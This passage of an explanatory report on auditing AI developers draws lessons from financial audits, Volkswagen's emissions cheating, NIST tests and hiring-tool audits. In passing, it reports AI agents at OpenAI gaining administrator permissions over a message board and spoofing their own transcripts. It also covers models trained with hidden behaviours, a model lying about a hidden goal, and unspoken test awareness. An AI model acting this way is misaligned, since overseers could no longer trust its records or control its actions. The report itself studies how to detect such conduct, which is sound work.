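*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to tools that put activations into words. A typical question asked for the currency of a country mentioned in the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two tools answered 64% of questions correctly, the same score the model got by reading the text. On Ministral 8B, the tool scored 61% and the text-only baseline 68%. These questions were a poor test of the tools because the text was enough to answer them. In further experiments, the tools' answers often came from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the model under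 study.

Where the text does contain evidence, any advantage from access to a model's internals depends on how good the text-only method is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. On one group of models, the agent identified the behaviour in 40.2% of runs using ordinary chat. Adding a tool that reads or changes activations raised this to an average of 46.9% across five such tools. But the agent reached 86.6% with a text-only tool, in which a second model writes many openings for the audited model to continue. A developer could accurately report that access to internals improved the audit without mentioning that a better text-only method improved it far more.

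Hollinsworth and colleagues tested activation-based detectors on AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task, and found that the best detector slightly outperformed text monitors. It had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The text monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, because the researchers expect reasoning to become less informative in future models. In at least one of the comparisons, the researchers also left out some strong monitors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which blocked too many requests. Both decisions are defensible, but the result doesn't show that the detectors beat the best available monitor with access to the full transcript.

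The same researchers also built a case in which two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the reasoning removed, a text monitor would have had no way to tell the two apart, while the detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Cases like this give an auditor a stronger argument for access to activations than a one-point lead on a benchmark does.

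### Comparing with another model

A score for one model is often hard to judge without another model's score next to it. Suppose a model deceives its users in 4% of test conversations. The developer could choose among at least three comparisons:

| Comparison model | Its deception rate | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 8% | Deception has halved |
| The same model without safety training | 20% | Safety training removes 80% of deception |
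| A competitor's model | 2% | The model deceives twice as often as its rival |

All three headlines would be true. Comparison with the previous model shows whether users who upgrade will be better off, comparison with the version without safety training shows what the training achieved, and comparison with the competitor shows whether customers have a more honest alternative. None of these comparisons shows whether 4% is acceptable. Judging that requires an independently set limit.

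An auditor can usually test a competitor's public model without the developer's help, but should use the same prompts, settings and scoring rule for both models. A version of the audited model without safety training normally has to come from the developer, and the auditor should ask which training steps it lacks. Comparing the models' internals is harder still, because a detector trained on one model's activations generally doesn't work on another's. If two companies each build their own detector, a difference in scores may come from the detectors rather than the models.

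The prompts also limit which differences can appear. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on their responses to 1,000 real user prompts, using one method based on a language model and another based on a sparse autoencoder. The two methods did about equally well. Both found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, and a manual check put the increase at 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. But neither detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could have revealed this, so a report of "no concerning differences" would have been accurate for those prompts but not for the model in general.

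### Fixing the comparisons in advance

Since several comparisons are usually defensible, an auditor should settle on them before seeing any results:

1. Write the finding as a difference, for example "this component matters more when the model lies than when it tells the truth". This makes the comparison explicit.
2. List the comparisons that would answer the question, choose a main one and record why. Rule out unsuitable ones now, since a critic can also make a finding disappear by choosing a bad comparison, as web text did for sycophancy.
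3. Add a check that ought to fail, such as random labels, a random model or a patch to unrelated components, and the best text-only method available.
4. Ask the developer which comparisons it has already run, including those it dropped. It may have seen results that the auditor hasn't, in which case the choice is fixed in advance only for the auditor.
5. Run all the comparisons and report every result. Mark any comparison that someone thought of afterwards.

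For circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varying the altered prompts and repeating the analysis on at least 100 random resamples of the data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the circuits from these repeated analyses share at least 80% of their connections on average. Their own circuits averaged 56% across three models and three tasks, so many published circuits might not meet this standard.

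The report should give the main result and the range across reference sets. In the credit example, it could state that ethnicity added 2.5 points compared with all applicants, and between 0.5 and 5 points across the three reference sets the auditor chose beforehand. The range covers only those comparisons, so it isn't a confidence interval. If the conclusion depends on the reference set, for example because ethnicity is the largest factor with one set but not with another, the auditor should report that as part of the finding.

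## How financial auditors and product testers handle evidence from the company

Financial auditors work largely from records the company keeps. Car regulators and face recognition testing laboratories depend on companies for the product itself. Each field has rules about who may choose and handle the evidence. The table compares US financial audits, EU checks on cars, and face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute.

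| | Financial audits | EU car checks | NIST face recognition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the sample? | The auditor | The manufacturer supplies cars for the first approval, and authorities pick cars for later checks | NIST |
| Who holds it? | The company holds its own records, and banks and customers hold theirs | For later checks, dealers, rental companies and owners | NIST, and vendors never see it |
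| What is the penalty for false evidence? | Prison in serious cases | EU fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, plus national penalties | None from NIST, which isn't a regulator |
| Does the rule carry over to AI models? | Mostly, but few outsiders can confirm a developer's records | For models on public sale, but not for internal ones | Only if the developer can't see or keep the test data |

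### Records that the company produces

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lets an auditor use information from the company under two conditions. The auditor must test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, and must judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

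Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test the accuracy of a company's sales list, an auditor picks sales from the list and looks for the matching delivery records. To test its completeness, the auditor starts with the delivery records and checks that each sale is on the list. METR's investigators ran a completeness test at OpenAI when they picked messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts behind them. An auditor who receives a set of transcripts therefore needs a second record of the same activity, such as server logs or billing data, preferably one that nobody compiled for the audit.

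Testing controls means examining the procedures that keep the records correct. For an AI developer's logs, the auditor would find out who can edit or delete a transcript and whether the system records those changes. This can take much less work than checking thousands of transcripts. But the controls have to cover everyone with access, which at OpenAI included the agents under investigation, because they had gained administrator permissions over the message board.

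A newer paragraph of the standard covers electronic information that the company received from someone else, such as purchase orders. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which for many companies means the 2026 accounts. The auditor must learn where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor then tests either the information for modifications or the controls that should prevent them. An AI developer that gives an auditor a contractor's test results is in the same position as a company that gives an auditor a customer's order.

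The PCAOB softened this requirement in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). It said it would not penalise auditors for skipping the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that the information was modified in a way that makes it unreliable. This is sensible for routine invoices, but AI auditors have much less experience on which to base such a judgement, and the agents at OpenAI had spoofed some of their own transcripts.

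Under the standard, an auditor may test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample. The auditor may pick items because they are large or suspicious, but can't project the results from those items to the whole population. OpenAI's first batches of transcripts were a selection of this kind. Testing every item is an option when the work can be automated. METR did this by having AI agents scan the full set of transcripts.

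Auditors generally consider evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company more reliable than evidence from inside it. They also consider evidence they get directly more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and original documents more reliable than copies. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so if an auditor doubts a developer's 1,000 test prompts, 10,000 more from the same source won't resolve the problem. Interviews with company staff aren't enough by themselves to show that a control works.

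The standard's rules on company specialists fit interpretability findings especially well. Companies often use their own specialists, such as engineers who estimate oil reserves, and an auditor may rely on their work. But the auditor has to consider whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement, test the company data that the specialist used, and evaluate the specialist's methods and important assumptions. A developer's interpretability team is a company specialist, so an auditor checking a feature label would need to examine the text the team used to produce the label as well as the team's qualifications.

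Auditors do not always meet these duties. In the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17% of the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors identified involved insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company information or other data, or of the controls over it.

### Why the auditor writes to the bank

Some records exist outside the company. If a company says it has €50 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank. This is called a confirmation, and the PCAOB's *AS 2310* governs it in audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

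The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly, to reduce the chance that someone intercepts or alters a message. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again to the auditor rather than accept a forwarded copy. If nothing arrives, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. For cash, the auditor must either use confirmations or look directly at the outside party's own records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website.

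A request can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in. According to the standard, blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people may answer because the forms take more effort.

The auditor also has to consider whether the outside party is biased or under pressure to give a misleading answer. If a messaging service carries the requests, the auditor has to check its relationship with the company. The auditor must not use the service if the company can override its protections against interception and alteration.

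This last rule is hard to apply to AI audits. When an auditor tests a model on the developer's servers, the prompts and answers pass through systems the developer controls, so the developer could make the substitution that Goyal and colleagues simulated. Auditors who followed the rule strictly could hardly test closed models at all. Until they can reach the model another way, they can at least record that the developer could have changed any answer.

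### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash did not exist. This was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. The US standards did not govern Wirecard's audits, but the case shows why those standards give the auditor control of confirmations and why that control may not be enough.

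The money was supposedly in escrow accounts, which a trustee holds on behalf of others. From 2016 to 2018, a director of Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore, signed letters stating that the firm held the money as trustee. The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of how the letters came about.

In February 2016, Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked Citadelle to confirm the balances at the end of 2015. The next month, Wirecard's chief operating officer sent Citadelle draft wording for the reply. Citadelle's director used this wording in three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed them to EY. Each letter described an account with between €30 million and a little over €66 million, but Citadelle was not holding this money for Wirecard.

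In May, a different Wirecard manager supplied the wording for further letters, and the director sent them to that manager. A rule against accepting replies through the company would have excluded these letters as confirmations, but not the March letters, because EY had asked Citadelle directly and received a direct answer. The March letters were unreliable because Citadelle was willing to repeat whatever Wirecard wrote.

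OCBC, the large Singapore bank where the money was supposed to be, would have been a better source. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports, citing people with first-hand knowledge, that EY did not check with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). A single reply from the bank could have exposed the fraud years earlier. EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which may have been a real obstacle, but an auditor who can't get an answer from the bank still doesn't know whether the money is there.

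Because of poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich, the trustee also nearly exposed the fraud in March 2016 through a statement by the Citadelle director, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard managers hurried to explain the statement, and the director then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. AS 1105 requires auditors to resolve inconsistent evidence, and a second statement from the same person is a weak way to do so.

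#### What a deeper investigation could establish

After press reports questioned Wirecard's revenue, its supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) appeared two months before Wirecard collapsed. KPMG had the trustee's letters but no bank statements or bank confirmations for about €1 billion in payments from 2016 to 2018. It could trace only a further €85 million, using statements from Wirecard's own bank, Wirecard Bank.

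Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate, and some documents took months to arrive. Wirecard told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its 2016 and 2017 meetings with business partners. KPMG received minutes of those meetings from EY four days before the date of the report.

KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. In its interim analysis, it found no sign that they differed materially from the amounts in Wirecard's accounts, and nothing that raised significant doubts about their authenticity. KPMG warned that this work was unfinished. Agreement between two sets of the company's own figures is weak evidence that the business was real. AI auditors can face the same problem when a large set of logs matches the developer's published rates perfectly.

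KPMG concluded, correctly given its evidence, that it could not determine whether the disputed revenue existed. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (The Irish Times, 2022) reports that when Wirecard failed, it admitted that half of its stated revenue did not exist. It also reports that the former head of accounting forged documents in early 2020 that then went to KPMG and EY, though he denied any part in the wider fraud.

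EY eventually found that balance confirmations for the €1.9 billion were false and told the German financial regulator, which notified prosecutors on 18 June 2020. This account comes from the *Fast Track Peer Review report* (2020), in which ESMA, the EU securities regulator, reviewed how the German authorities handled the case.

#### The penalties

A Singapore court sentenced the Citadelle director to 10 years in prison in January 2026 for 13 false letters covering more than €1.1 billion. A British businessman received six and a half years for instigating five of them. Both men said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026).

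In another Singapore case, a director of a different firm carelessly signed seven balance letters at the Citadelle director's request without checking the bank account. He was jailed for four weeks, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024). His letters were as false as the others, so an auditor could not have told from the letters alone whether the signer was careless or dishonest.

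Germany's audit regulator also fined Wirecard's auditor, EY's German firm, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, although it could renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. The trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing, still had no verdict in April 2026 after more than 260 sessions, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026).

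To apply this lesson, an AI auditor has to find a source like the bank, one that knows the fact independently and has no reason to repeat the developer's version. Sometimes there is such a source, such as Hugging Face in the OpenAI investigation. A customer might confirm what a model did in the customer's systems, and a cloud provider might confirm how much computing a training run used, though some cloud providers are also large investors in the developers. But usually nobody outside the company has a record of what happens inside the model.

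### Volkswagen and the official emissions test

Laboratories measure a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the test. The software tracked signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them and could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

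Researchers at West Virginia University had published the first strong evidence in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads using portable equipment. The cars came from rental companies and a private owner. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit on the official test in a California state laboratory.

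The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit in most road driving. This showed that a diesel car could meet the limit outside the laboratory and that the portable equipment wasn't simply reading too high.

The road tests showed that the laboratory results didn't represent normal driving, but they didn't show why. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted to the test-detecting software only after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges that included obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

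#### Who picks the car now

In the EU, a national authority approves a type of car for the whole market. Before the scandal, approval relied heavily on tests of cars that the manufacturer supplied, with little independent checking afterwards. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, kept the initial approval but added checks on cars already on the market. Each member state must carry out at least one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, with a minimum of five. If a country carries out more than five, at least a fifth must include full emissions tests. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine manufacturers.

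Separate EU rules have also required new types of car to pass a road test with portable equipment since 2017. At first, these cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and to give manufacturers time to adapt. So regulators still had to negotiate a threshold after settling who would pick the car.

An auditor can do much the same with a publicly sold AI model by opening ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those it gives through the access the developer set up for the audit. A consistent difference would suggest that the two aren't the same system, although the cause might be harmless, such as a different default setting. This doesn't work for models that only the company's staff can use, or for activations, which ordinary customers can't see.

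A car has a defeat device only if someone writes software to recognise the test, but a language model may recognise a test from its wording without anyone having intended this, as Anthropic's figures on unspoken test awareness suggest. AS 1105 warns of a similar problem with people, who may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. An auditor who finds that a model behaves better in tests than in use has found a discrepancy like the one found on the road in 2014, but needs further evidence before blaming the developer.

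### Face recognition tests on images that vendors never see

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. In its ongoing programme, a developer sends NIST its software as a compiled program that works with a standard interface. The developer also submits the program's output on a small set of sample images, and NIST runs the program on the same images to check that it behaves identically on NIST's computers. NIST then runs the program on large collections of images that it does not share, such as visa photographs and police mugshots, and publishes the results.

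In the simplest test, the program compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. NIST knows whether both show the same person, so it can set a threshold and count how often the program matches two different people or fails to match two photographs of one person. The results are comparable across developers because their programs are all tested on the same images with the same scoring rule.

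Because NIST controls the images, it can also ask questions that a vendor might not have. In a 2019 study, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images of more than 8 million people. For many algorithms, the false match rate in one-to-one comparisons was 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. A vendor that tested mainly on white faces could honestly have reported a low overall error rate.

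The software a developer submits to NIST may not be the product it sells. Most of the images come from situations such as visa applications, where people face the camera, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the software will perform on blurry footage from a shop. Developers never see the images, but they can still learn something from repeated submissions, which is one reason NIST limits how often they can submit. Outsiders can't inspect the images either, so they have to trust NIST's labels.

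NIST doesn't punish companies for exaggerating, but regulators can under consumer protection law. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without competent testing but didn't include a fine.

The main obstacle to copying NIST's method is that developers of the most capable language models keep the weights on their own servers, whereas face recognition companies send their software to the tester. An auditor therefore has to run the reserve set on the developer's servers, after which the developer could have a copy. The set may still be useful if the developer has promised not to keep it or train on it, but the auditor then depends on that promise. The same risk applies to Epoch AI's unseen FrontierMath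 problems after the first run. Using a new set for each audit avoids the risk, but writing and labelling each one takes considerable work.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Financial auditors and product testers can use settled measures. A bank balance has a correct value in euros, emissions have a legal limit in grams per kilometre, and two photographs either show the same person or don't. AI auditors have no equally settled way to measure deception or awareness of being tested. For example, the rate of unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview depended heavily on whether Anthropic counted turns or conversations. An independent sample doesn't help resolve a dispute over such a number until both sides agree on the unit and the scoring rule. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that auditors need meaningful safety and security standards to audit against, and say that standards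 for how developers should work with outside assessors are nascent. Developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

AI products also change faster than cars. A car maker that alters an approved model has to tell the approval authority, which decides whether the car needs new tests. An AI developer can usually change a product's weights, instructions or filters overnight without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate during the assessment may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

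A financial auditor confirms an account balance on a particular date, and the confirmation remains true even if money leaves the account the next day. Similarly, an AI auditor can tie a finding to a date and an exact version of the model, together with its instructions and filters. Readers then need a way to tell whether that version is still in use, and usually only the developer knows.

AI developers also face weaker penalties for misleading auditors. Under US law, a listed company's officers and directors may not mislead its auditor, and wilful violations can lead to prison. AI developers have few comparable duties towards outside auditors, most of whom work under private contracts. A 2025 California law set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, among other violations. That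 is a small sum for such a company, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An AI auditor therefore can't rely on the threat of punishment as much as a financial auditor can, and that threat didn't prevent 13 false letters in finance.

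## Audits of hiring software and online platforms that ran on company data

Auditors of algorithms work under looser rules than financial auditors, and the audited company has often supplied the data. In several cases, someone later obtained fuller data or a second set of figures, which revealed what could not be seen in the original data.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants in New York City. Employers can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either.

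The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women:

impact ratio for women = (45 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.9

US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but it doesn't set a minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

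If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often set a different cut-off, and a tool that places equal shares of men and women above the median could still put far fewer women in the top tenth, which may be the only part of the list a recruiter reads.

#### Who supplies the data

The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning data from the tool's real use. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), published with the city's rules for applying it, includes two worked examples. In one, the employer gives the auditor its own data. In the other, the vendor provides data it has collected from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it has also given the auditor its own or has never used the tool before.

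Any other data counts as test data. An employer can rely on an audit that uses test data only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result. The published summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how the test data was produced.

These rules give the company a lot of discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't stop a company from excluding some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the public summary discloses the exclusion. The rules also don't specify how the auditor should get access to the tool.

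#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One audit used a random number generator to score invented applicants. If every group's scores come from the same generator, the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

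When an employer's audit used historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from that employer. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue published audits with many identical figures, probably because the figures came from the same analysis. The rules allow this kind of pooling, so it isn't necessarily illegal.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and the rules leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose that 20 more people apply in the example above and don't give their sex. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them all, the selection rate for women is 45/120, and the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If the tool advances all 20, the ratio rises to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumption is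 extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure was 28% when the missing applicants were assumed to be spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

An auditor can calculate these bounds if the company adds only one figure, the number of missing applicants. The company usually also has the selection rate for those applicants, which would narrow the bounds further.

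Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Soon after the law took effect, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched for audits and found only 13 different reports. They called this "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean that an employer has broken the law or that it has concluded the law doesn't apply. An employer with a bad result could decide that the law doesn't apply and keep the result private. The published audits may therefore all be accurate and still show better results than the unpublished ones.

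#### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

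Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, carries out Local Law 144 audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had received very few complaints, and the test calls suggest that many complaints would not have reached it, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean much. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

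Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has gained funding, staff and a new research and analytics division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Stricter checks of published summaries would catch missing figures and unsuitable auditors, but not applicants that a company had left out of the data without saying so, because an outsider would need a second record of the applications to notice.

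### Two studies of the same hiring tool

The hiring company pymetrics let outside researchers examine its software twice, with very different results. Applicants play a set of short online games. A model compares their play with that of an employer's successful employees, then recommends some of the applicants.

#### The cooperative audit

A team from Northeastern University published the first study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in 2021. The paper describes what it calls a cooperative audit. The company, pymetrics, agreed to the audit, funded it, and gave the auditors its source code, documentation and data. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they didn't materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

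The audit addressed five questions, all about whether the software did what pymetrics promised. Before deploying a model, the company tested it on a "bias group" of past players who had given their sex and race. This group typically contained over 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. Pymetrics retrained any model with an impact ratio below 0.8 and dropped it if it couldn't find a version that passed. The auditors found that the code carried out this procedure faithfully and had enough safeguards against mistakes and deliberate misuse.

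The audit covered only tests before deployment, so it didn't measure what happened to real applicants. It also tested only fairness, not whether the games predict job performance, which critics of game-based hiring have long doubted. The auditors were open about these limits. They argue that an audit should be practical and constructive as well as independent, so that companies have a reason to take part. That's a fair point about voluntary audits, since a company can refuse one it expects to fail. But it also means that the company's own promises set the standard, and an employer that reads only "passed an independent audit" could easily think the audit covered more than it did.

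#### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of how a hiring tool treated real applicants. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, well above 0.8, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported a similar result. When the outside researchers examined each position separately, however, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact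 only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the many positions tested. Without this correction, the 10.6% would be 17.6%.

Co-author Sarah Bana explains in Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that a tool could favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

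| Position | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

US employment guidelines consider each job separately, so the relevant rows are the first two. But New York City's example for Local Law 144 pools a vendor's data from multiple employers, as in the last row. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference.

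The new results don't show that the 2021 audit was wrong. A model can pass on a balanced group of past players and still fail on applicants for a particular job, who may play the games differently. This could explain the new results, but Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

In 2021, pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players completed its survey on gender and race, but in the later dataset only about 40% of applicants had given their race. Employers can decide not to let pymetrics collect this information, which may explain much of the gap. The researchers think the missing data led them to underestimate the adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race.

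Both studies relied on the company's data. In the second study, an agreement barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research, although the researchers had to keep proprietary information confidential. Their data had one row per application, labelled with position and employer, so they could group it in ways pymetrics hadn't. An auditor who receives only totals can check the arithmetic but can't find problems that disappear when the data are combined.

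### The Facebook users missing from a research dataset

In 2018, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, a body led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Its main dataset, released in 2020, covered tens of millions of web links shared on Facebook. For each link, the dataset gave estimates of how many people had seen, clicked on or shared it, broken down by country, age and gender. Figures for US users were also broken down by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the political pages they followed. Facebook added random noise to the numbers to protect users' privacy.

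In August 2021, Facebook published a separate report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found that its figures didn't match those in the research dataset. Facebook then acknowledged that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it couldn't estimate. It apologised and called the omission a technical error. Data from other countries wasn't affected.

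The missing half of users had no known political leaning, so leaving them out could distort research on politics. Suppose a false story about the election reached 20% of the users with a known leaning but only 4% of the others. Researchers using the dataset would find that the story reached 20% of users, when the true figure was 12%. They may also have been less suspicious of the numbers because the added noise made small discrepancies normal.

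Researchers had been using the dataset for more than a year when the error came to light. Without access to the underlying records, they could find it only once they had a second set of figures on the same activity. Both sets came from Facebook, so, as with Wirecard's figures, a match would have been only weak evidence that nothing was missing.

### Meta's studies of the 2020 US election

A later project gave academics much more influence over the research. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) began a set of studies with outside academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans before the analysis and had the final say over what the papers said. Privacy and legal constraints still kept them from handling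 the raw data, so Meta's employees did that work.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He considered the studies rigorous and ethical but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model for future work. Meta's staff knew what data the company had and how its systems worked, while the academics could ask only for things they knew about. Final control over the text doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can't write about data they don't know exists.

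#### The dispute over the news feed

In one of the studies, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment involved about 23,000 users and ran from late September to late December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, didn't change significantly. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

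Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned this conclusion in 2024. Around the election, Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit the spread of false claims, including changes to how the algorithm ranked posts. These measures were in force for much of the experiment. Using other data on what Facebook users saw, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell when the measures began and rose again after they ended. The comparison group therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual, which would have made the chronological feed look worse than at other times.

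Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had described the study period and warned that the results might differ under other conditions. Meta said it had announced the emergency measures publicly at the time. The editors of *Science* decided against a correction but published the criticism and a commentary on why the context mattered.

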